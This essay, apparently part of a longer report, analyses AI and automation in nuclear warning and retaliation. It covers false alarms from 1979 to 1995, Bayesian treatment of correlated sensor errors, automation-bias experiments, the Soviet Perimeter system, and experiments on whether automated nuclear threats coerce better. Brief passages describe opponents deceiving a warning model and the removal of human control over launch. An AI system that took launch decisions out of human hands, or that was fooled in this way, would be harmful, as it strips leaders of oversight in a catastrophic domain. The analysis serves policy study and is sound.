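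A decision-support program could apply this to the explosion at sea. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that it was a warning and a 20 per cent chance that it was an accident. Suppose also that wrongly dismissing the warning would do 10 units of harm and wrongly dismissing the accident would do 100. With these invented numbers, the accident deserves more attention, because the expected harm from dismissing it is 20 units (0.2 × 100), compared with 8 for the warning (0.8 × 10). A program that reported only the most likely explanation would leave the accident out.

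### No data on nuclear war between nuclear powers

All five forms depend on judgements about something that has never happened. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that forecasters normally calibrate against many past cases, and that there are almost none here. The attacks on Japan are a poor guide because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not force a surrender by threatening to use them. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories found that data on conflict in general were sparse and designed the SIGNAL war game to produce some. Game data can show how players respond to different weapons or rules, but players may not act as they would in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die.

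Experts can still give very precise estimates. The Open Nuclear Network (2026) reports that forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 per cent, rising to 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1 per cent if it does not. These numbers are consistent with each other if the forecasters thought there was about a 9 per cent chance of such a deployment. No one can check in the same way whether 1.3 per cent is right, and a program that uses it as an input will not become more accurate by reporting its output to more decimal places.

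### When the opponent knows the rule says "never"

A ban on recommending nuclear use seems the simplest way to put the nuclear taboo or MAD into software. The objection is that an opponent has less to fear if it knows about the ban and knows that leaders follow the software's recommendations. This is a version of the old paradox of threatening what one would not do.

In a small test using the Livermore tree, Edmunds and colleagues gave Blue a "no first use" policy by setting the probability of Blue using nuclear weapons first to zero. Late in the war, this made Red switch from backing down to sending more conventional forces in about 8 per cent of the combinations of weights. Removing all of Blue's nuclear weapons caused the same switch in about 12 per cent. These figures count combinations of weights, so they do not mean an attack becomes 8 or 12 per cent more likely.

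The result is weaker evidence against a "never" rule than it looks. It assumes that Red completely believes the pledge, and Red's losses then fall because the designers removed one possible cause of them. The pledge also did not significantly change whether Red attacked or how often Red itself chose to use a nuclear weapon.

The objection also depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on recommending a first strike leaves the threat of retaliation intact and may reassure an opponent who fears being disarmed. A ban on recommending any nuclear use would weaken deterrence only if the opponent thought that the leaders could not or would not act without the software's advice. An American president can order a strike without a computer's recommendation, so the government could announce that its systems will never recommend one and still leave an attacker uncertain about what the president would do.

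## Judging whether an attack is under way

Any program that applies nuclear doctrine must start with an account of what has happened, especially whether missiles are on their way. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the government plans to respond to a warning.

### Launching on warning or waiting

A government that fears losing its land-based missiles has a reason to launch on warning. In the invented country used earlier, launching in time would let it use most of the 384 missiles that an attack on its silos would otherwise destroy. An attacker who expects this gains little by aiming at silos, so a policy of launching on warning may discourage the attack. The policy also appeals to a government that doubts its command links would survive the first explosions.

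Leaders who launch before incoming missiles land must act on sensor data alone. They cannot recall a ballistic missile, so if a false alarm convinces them, they will start a war while believing they are responding to an attack. A government that can absorb a strike can wait for better evidence, such as nuclear explosions on its territory. If the attack is real, it will lose weapons and perhaps its leaders by waiting, and it can retaliate only if enough of its submarines, mobile missiles and communications survive.

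Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that a high-level Soviet commission in the late 1960s rejected launch on warning and recommended riding out an attack. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to give leaders much time. According to one document, Soviet planners accepted that only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers would survive, but thought that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

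The Soviet procedure split the decision into two steps. If an alarm looked credible, leaders could send a "preliminary command", which activated the links needed for a launch order but launched nothing. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still in progress, but even then the procedure relied on detecting explosions first. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) called launch on warning an important building block of both sides' deterrence policies. The 2025 account describes it as something the Soviet system could technically do but did not depend on.

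Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, since the reasons for waiting have not changed. In the late 1970s, US planners made "launch under attack" an option in the war plan. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's argument that this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm an attack.

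The same warning software is much more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning, because no later step would catch a mistake.

### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, then on the White House security staff, later described night-time calls that the National Security Archive links to this alarm. Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

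According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had been refused the money. After the failure, it got a test centre away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the centre's cost at $16 million.

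Officers caught the error by checking the sensor data directly. The satellites showed no launches, and the radar sites reported no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, which made staff sceptical from the start.

A cheap electronic component caused the false alarms of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced them almost minute by minute for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the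 Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, the Department of Defense admitted that software installed after 3 June to recognise the error did not immediately do so.

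Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the crews within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The crews could check the sensors because satellite and submarine-warning radar data also went straight to each command post, without passing through NORAD's computers. There was still confusion, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

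Sources disagree about how close these alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at each step and no one had ever convened the final conference, which brings in the president. An opinion article on the defence site Warrior Maven cites their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that the same errors could have had much worse consequences during a crisis or during Soviet missile tests. The Senate's evidence about the 1980 alarms is good, but it comes from two days when nobody had much reason to expect an attack.

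### Petrov and the autumn sun

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre south of Moscow. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators saw no launches in the picture from the satellite's sensors, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

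In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause from the satellite's orbit. The Soviet satellites watched American missile fields from a very shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana briefly lined up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the computer would have counted more launches as different clouds caught the light. The official investigation reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting, which fits this account. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic, so that two satellites watched the same fields from very different angles.

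Petrov doubted the warning because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, the satellite system was new and unproven, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after the satellites did.

The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, as others had before it, and Podvig found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act. At worst, leaders could have sent the preliminary command. The records are thin and rely heavily on memoirs, but they suggest that the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before launching protected the world at least as much as Petrov's judgement did. If a country had planned to launch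 on warning, avoiding war would have depended on Petrov being right.

### What an alarm proves

Petrov gave the alarm less weight because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much to discount an alarm for that reason.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When it sounds, the probability of an attack is:

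(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The sensor is very accurate, but ten out of eleven of its alarms are false because days without an attack are far more common than days with one. The table shows the expected results over ten million days, 1,000 of which include an attack.

| Evidence | Days with an attack | Days without one | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor sounds | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
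| Two independent sensors both sound | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| One sounds and an independent one stays silent | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors both sound, but they err together once in 10,000 days | 980 | about 1,000 | about 50% |

Roughly speaking, the 1979 and 1980 alarms were recognized as false because a second sensor detected no attack. The lack of a detection is evidence against an attack only if the sensor would have detected one by then. In the first minutes of the 1983 alarm, the Soviet radars would not yet have done so.

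The bottom row matters most for AI. A fault that makes both sensors err together on one day in 10,000 is a hundred times more common than two independent errors on the same day. When both sensors report an attack, this fault lowers the probability that the attack is real from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. Adding a third and a fourth sensor with the same fault would not raise that probability.

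The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack. One in 10,000 a day is rather high, since it implies about a 3.6 per cent chance each year. At one in a million a day, an alarm from the single sensor would mean a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis, at one in 100 a day, the same alarm would mean a 91 per cent chance. An AI system's estimate of 91 per cent therefore combines a political judgement about the crisis with a technical one about the signal, and a reviewer should ask to see the two separately.

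False alarms can also be much more frequent than one in 1,000 days. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about possible threats to North America that had been detected, or about one every four days. They called four higher-level "threat assessment" conferences, including one about the decaying orbit of an old rocket body and another about a Soviet training launch. If those four count as the false alarms, the rate was one in 137 days. With the other numbers unchanged, an alarm would then have meant a 1.3 per cent chance of attack.

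How certain leaders should be before launching depends on what they lose by waiting. Let F be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and B the benefit of launching before impact if the attack is real. Launching is the better choice only if the probability of attack is above:

F / (F + B)

If F is 1,000 and B is 200, the threshold is 83 per cent. In the crisis example, that government would launch on a warning from one sensor. If secure submarines reduce B to 10, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, about the certainty that two fully independent sensors can give. A large B is hard to justify in any case, because launching early saves missiles but does not stop the incoming warheads.

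### Combining several feeds in one model

American practice already calls for two sensors that rely on different physics, because sunlight can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but not by a radar. AI systems that merge many feeds into one assessment can undo this protection. If every feed passes through the same model, an error in that model affects all of them, and agreement among ten sensors may be no stronger evidence than a report from one. The errors of 1979 and 1980 also arose at this stage, when the sensors worked correctly but the computers and communications behind them produced false indications of an attack.

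The remedy is to give the people assessing a possible attack some data that bypasses the model. In June 1980, the officers could compare NORAD's processed data with data straight from the sensors. A reviewer should check whether at least two feeds still reach the assessors without passing through the shared software, and whether the screen shows them when those feeds disagree.

Proving that a shared fault is rare is also difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without an error. They can replay recorded data much faster than that, but a replay tests only the conditions that were recorded. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, because a program that always answered "no attack" would be right on 99.99 per cent of the days in the example.

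### What machine learning could improve

Machine learning is well suited to much of the routine work. American satellites of the Cold War type already remove many false signals by comparing each bright spot with the same place ten seconds earlier and later, since a missile moves and a reflection mostly stays put. A learned model could use many more features at once, and the filters for false tracks and faulty sensors that Agahi describes are attempts to do this. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. If such tools cut independent false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance that an alarm from the single sensor in the example meant a real attack would rise from 9 to 50 per cent.

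The improvement depends on having records of what caused earlier errors. Forden and colleagues note that American satellites sent only about half a per cent of their data to the ground and discarded the rest in orbit, whereas Soviet satellites sent down nearly everything. Soviet engineers could therefore build a detailed archive of clouds, reflections and other natural backgrounds, which would be excellent training material today.

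### What it could make worse

Even a good archive has gaps. The Soviet satellite system formally entered service in December 1982, so the 1983 alarm came around its first autumn equinox in service. A model trained on data from the previous nine months might have made the same mistake as the software. No archive contains a real large-scale attack, so developers must simulate them, and the model learns to recognise the kind of attack its developers imagined.

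Unfamiliar rockets cause a similar problem. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from that site. On Russian radar, its speed, altitude and discarded parts looked like those of an American Trident submarine missile, and its path was one that an attacker might use to blind Russian radars before a larger strike. Norway had announced the launch by letter, but the notice seems not to have reached the radar operators. Forden and colleagues think that Russian leaders ruled out a large attack because their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. Podvig doubts Boris Yeltsin's claim that he used the nuclear briefcase that day. Matching the rocket against known missiles, one of the uses proposed for AI, would probably have strengthened the false identification.

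An opponent may also try to deceive the model by hiding a real launch among signals the software has learned to ignore, or set off repeated false alarms until officers stop believing them. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. A model that learns from its own false alarms could also start to discount real warnings, and an opponent could trigger false alarms for that purpose.

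A single confidence score can hide the inconsistencies that help officers recognize a false alarm. In June 1980, officers knew that something was broken because the number of missiles on their displays kept changing and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Software built to reconcile conflicting inputs might have combined those contradictions into one plausible attack. If the score cannot be traced to particular sensors, officers have nothing to check in the few minutes available.

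A warning system can also mistake a small attack for a large one. The 1980 fault could turn no missiles into 2 or 200, depending on which digit it changed, and those two attacks would warrant completely different responses. Soviet warning software sorted alarms into categories such as "a single target" and "a massive launch", and Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile. A model trained mainly on simulations of huge attacks may classify the first few launches of a limited strike as the start of a huge one. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would lead to the opposite error of dismissing a real limited strike as a false alarm, because a government that believed in limited options might fire about that many. A warning system therefore needs to estimate the number of missiles and their likely targets separately from the probability that an attack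 is happening, with a margin of error for each.

Hart and Goldwater long ago advised keeping the job of deciding whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding, since each involves different considerations and both would be done under enormous pressure. Their advice bears directly on the purchase of decision-support systems, because a product that assesses the attack and ranks the responses in one model would combine the two jobs again.

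### Whether people would catch the machine's mistake

American officials relied on people to catch computer errors, and in the known cases people did. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, could weaken that safeguard. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, but according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

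In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for both errors. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

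Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with only seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

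In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of advice, human or machine, was well tested. The public showed no clear sign of this sensible reaction.

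The rate of algorithm aversion was almost the same for cadets (44.4 per cent of rounds) and the public (45.1 per cent). These figures probably overstate aversion. The totals match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI already agreed with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

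The result on automation bias is encouraging, but it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one course, working for a small amount of extra credit. They took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this problem, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

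The results also probably look better than they would in nuclear warning, because the experiment measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer themselves. An officer facing a fused assessment of a missile attack is closer to someone in the harder rounds, where part of the evidence was hidden. The experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would miss an attack because the machine gave no warning. Cadets in their early twenties may also behave differently from generals.

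In Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, and those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance faded among those who knew the most. A short training course on AI for senior officials might therefore increase automation bias.

More reliable machines may also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Soviet officers had learned to distrust their unreliable equipment. When a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert, only one obeyed. Officers would learn to trust an AI system that was right for ten years, and when it failed they would have had less practice than Petrov at doubting their equipment.

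## Automated retaliation and automated threats

An officer who can stop a mistaken launch can also refuse to retaliate after a real attack, and MAD depends on each side believing that the other would retaliate. Yet a country would have to carry out that threat only after it had failed to deter an attack. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asked what a nation would achieve by retaliating after a surprise attack had obliterated it. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them dominating the post-war world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps release enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka considered the moral reasons against firing conclusive. If an attacker expects its victim to agree, the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter it.

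The threat is even harder to believe when a country makes it on behalf of an ally. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Threats made for gain are probably the least believable. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A machine that launches without a further human order is the most literal way for the threatener to bind itself, because a computer follows its program even if the result is suicidal, unless someone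 has programmed it not to.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to convince the other that they will never swerve, although a collision would be disastrous for both. One driver can win by throwing their steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees this in time and can still steer.

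In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) described a less drastic method. If a leader says "I may retaliate", the opponent knows the leader still has a choice and can guess that the leader would choose not to. Schelling's alternative was to create a situation in which war might start even if the leader tried to prevent it. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope where a climber may slip and drag down anyone on the same rope. He used "brinkmanship" to mean deliberately creating a shared risk of war that one does not fully control. A small war can create such a risk because a false alarm, panic or a misunderstanding could turn it into a large one.

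Schelling's clearest example is a black box that a government sets down, containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day with a known probability of starting a total war. The box will run until the opponent complies, and the government demonstrates that it cannot stop the box. Schelling thought that making such a device more automatic could make it less risky, because the opponent would have less reason to hold out hoping that the government would lose its nerve.

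He also explained why the odds must be low. An ordinary deterrent threat, however terrible, does no harm if it works, but the box is dangerous from the first day, even if the opponent has already decided to comply and only needs time.

### Kavka's paradox

Automation also seems to offer a way around a moral problem. Kavka described "special deterrent situations", which meet four conditions:

1. A defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to harm innocent people in return.
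2. That intention would very likely work.
3. The threatened harm is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the attack or smaller.
4. If the attack happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Bluffing would not work in these cases, because the opponent would probably find out.

Kavka argued that in such a situation it is right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. That belief is usually sound, since most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also influences the opponent, and if deterrence works, the occasion for the wrongful act never comes.

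A second paradox in Kavka's argument is that a rational and morally good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it. Such a leader could try to form the intention but could not succeed without becoming less rational or less good.

Other philosophers rejected part of Kavka's first claim. Anthony Kenny held that intending to retaliate is wrong too, while David Gauthier held that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), agreed with Kavka, arguing that intending to retaliate and retaliating are separate acts and can be judged separately. But he doubted that the paradox applied to American nuclear deterrence. He also listed ways to deter without intending to retaliate, including making retaliation automatic.

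A machine does avoid the second paradox, because no leader has to intend a future act that they would think wrong, but somebody still has to switch it on, knowing what it would do. Kavka's argument for forming the intention also assumes that the risk of actually killing innocent people is small. If we apply the same condition to a machine, the moral case for it depends partly on how often it would fire by mistake. And if deterrence failed, the survivors could no longer choose not to kill anyone else.

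### How Perimeter worked

The best-known real system of this kind is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Much of the public evidence comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the early 1990s. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, assemble these and later accounts into roughly this sequence:

1. The Soviet authorities would activate the system during a crisis.
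2. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, which accounts put at anything from about 15 minutes to an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
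5. The officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

In this version, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the decision to launch with people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead describes it as automatic, with little chance of overriding it once triggered. In the interviews, Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev indicated that the system was active but left it unclear how much of it was automatic. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that Soviet engineers had investigated or perhaps developed such a system but that it never entered service. They may have been talking about a fully automatic version. Schwartz and Horowitz think that some form of Perimeter may still be active today.

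Accounts also differ on what would trigger the transfer of launch authority. Horowitz and colleagues describe a system that waits for an order to halt and transfers authority if none arrives. Schwartz and Horowitz describe one that checks for a working communications link to the leadership and transfers authority if the link has failed, on the assumption that the leaders are dead. If the leaders were alive and the link worked, but nobody sent an order in the confusion, the officers would receive launch authority under the first description but not under the second.

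Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear explosion, which protected it against false alarms from satellites and radars. The communications check added less protection than it seems to, because one explosion could both set off the sensors and cut the links. An accidental detonation near a command centre, or a limited strike that happened to damage communications, might therefore look like an attack that had killed the leadership.

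According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leadership. It may have made launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died would feel less pressure to launch at once on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, which would make no sense if the system had been meant to frighten Americans. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* mocks a secret doomsday machine for the same reason. Because Perimeter was secret, we cannot learn from its history whether an announced machine would make an opponent back down.

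### Whether the United States needs a dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple American command and communications before anyone could order retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, quotes Lowther and McGiffin's conclusion that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The two have since repeated the case in a second article, which *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also cites.

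Lowther and McGiffin's argument combines two problems that need different machines. Saving land-based missiles from a fast attack would require a machine that launches on warning, with nobody to catch a false alarm. A machine meant to ensure retaliation after the leadership is killed could wait until it detected nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, so it would hardly need to be fast.

Some options for dealing with the second problem do not automate the decision. From 1968 the United States had an automated network that could send out a launch order once a person had started the process, even if the command centres were then destroyed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to military commanders in certain circumstances. An officer with this authority might launch without good reason, but can at least doubt the evidence.

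Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, replied in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". They supported using AI for other jobs, such as looking for weaknesses in a country's own command system and helping to verify arms control agreements. But they wanted a person who could be held accountable to make decisions about targeting and using nuclear weapons.

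Critics also worry that hackers could try to set off the machine or, before a first strike, to disable it. If a government had come to rely on the machine and neglected its other links, disabling it might be enough to prevent retaliation. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not fully protect it, because the American and Israeli Stuxnet attack damaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz even though the plant's systems were disconnected.

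Another common objection is that automated systems act too quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. This is a fair analogy for a system that fires on warning, but a poor one for a system that waits up to an hour after a nuclear explosion. A human override may help less than it seems. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

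Most of these objections apply to any country, but the benefits of automation vary. As Horowitz argued, a state that trusts its submarines has less to gain from it than one that expects to be disarmed. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that only a few trusted people control them.

### How small a risk is enough to coerce

Whether a nuclear threat works depends partly on what the target would lose by giving in. Call that stake S, and call the loss from nuclear use D. Both are measured against the outcome in which the target resists and nothing happens. As in the calculation for limited nuclear use, the target should compare expected losses. It should resist only while p, the chance that resisting leads to nuclear use, is small enough:

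p < S / D

This ratio is the critical risk. Schelling derived the same threshold using different units.

Suppose the target would lose 5 units by conceding and 1,000 from nuclear use. The critical risk is then 0.5 per cent. If the target thinks there is a 0.2 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, its expected loss from resisting is 2 units, so it resists. If an automated system raises the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 units and the target should concede. This holds even if the target is unsure that the system exists, because a 1 per cent chance that it exists and would fire is enough.

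The same machine might also fire by accident. If the accident risk is 0.01 per cent a day, it adds up to about 0.3 per cent over 30 days, whatever the target does. The risk makes the crisis more dangerous but doesn't necessarily give the owner leverage, because the target has no reason to concede if the risk will continue anyway.

The owner can use the accident risk as leverage if the target believes that a concession will get the machine switched off. The machine then works like Schelling's box. The cumulative risk would pass 0.5 per cent on the 51st day, so a target that expected to hold out that long would do better to concede at the start.

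The owner also bears the accident risk. If it would gain 5 units from a concession and lose 1,000 from nuclear use, its expected loss from leaving the machine on for 30 days is 3 units, more than half of what it would gain from the concession.

The owner must also allow for the chance that the target resists anyway. If the machine is certain to fire when the target resists, the threat is worth making only if the owner is about 99.8 per cent sure the target will concede. If the chance of firing is only 0.6 per cent, it still exceeds the critical risk, but the owner can accept up to an 18 per cent chance of resistance. Without the accident risk, the owner could accept up to 45 per cent.

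| Chance that the machine fires if the target resists | Owner's expected loss if the target resists | Highest acceptable chance of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.6% | 6 | 18% |

*Both rows include the accident risk over 30 days. The losses in the middle column leave it out.*

A machine that is certain to fire is a very bad choice for anyone who might have misjudged the opponent. The small chance of firing that Schelling proposed is much better for the owner, but it requires a device whose chance of firing is known and close to the intended figure. Engineers would struggle to show that a real launch system met that standard, and the opponent would also have to believe them.

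The formula also weakens the case for automating retaliation against a full-scale attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 units from a successful first strike and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 0.5 per cent. Hardly any government could be more than 99.5 per cent sure that the survivors of a nuclear attack would not retaliate. Human control of retaliation is therefore a credible enough deterrent in this case, as long as the survivors have weapons and working communications.

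The attacker could have much more at stake, however, if it thought it was about to be attacked. If it expected to lose half as much by waiting as it would from retaliation, the critical risk would be 50 per cent. Doubts about the victim's will to retaliate would then matter more.

### Three experiments with a Russian threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing. Their three experiments used the same basic story, set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has formally ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

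In the first experiment, in September 2023, researchers randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read different versions of the threat. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on. Another group read a vaguer threat, which was less credible and less effective than the two explicit ones.

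Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. Their average estimate was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for the human-controlled one. They were also less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposing British military action, compared with 10.9 per cent under the human-controlled threat. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported military action.

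Participants who read about the automated system also put the chance of accidental Russian nuclear use more than 13 points higher. The researchers had also predicted that the automated threat would make participants see Russia as more threatening and increase their support for military spending and their opposition to British nuclear disarmament, but it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat pushes them close to their limits.

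The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants from the public. The researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because that contrast might have exaggerated the effect. The automated threat was still significantly more credible. Participants were again somewhat less willing to cross the red line, but this difference was not statistically significant. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz report a credibility increase of over 13 points in a sample of over 1,000, so the figure probably comes from this experiment.

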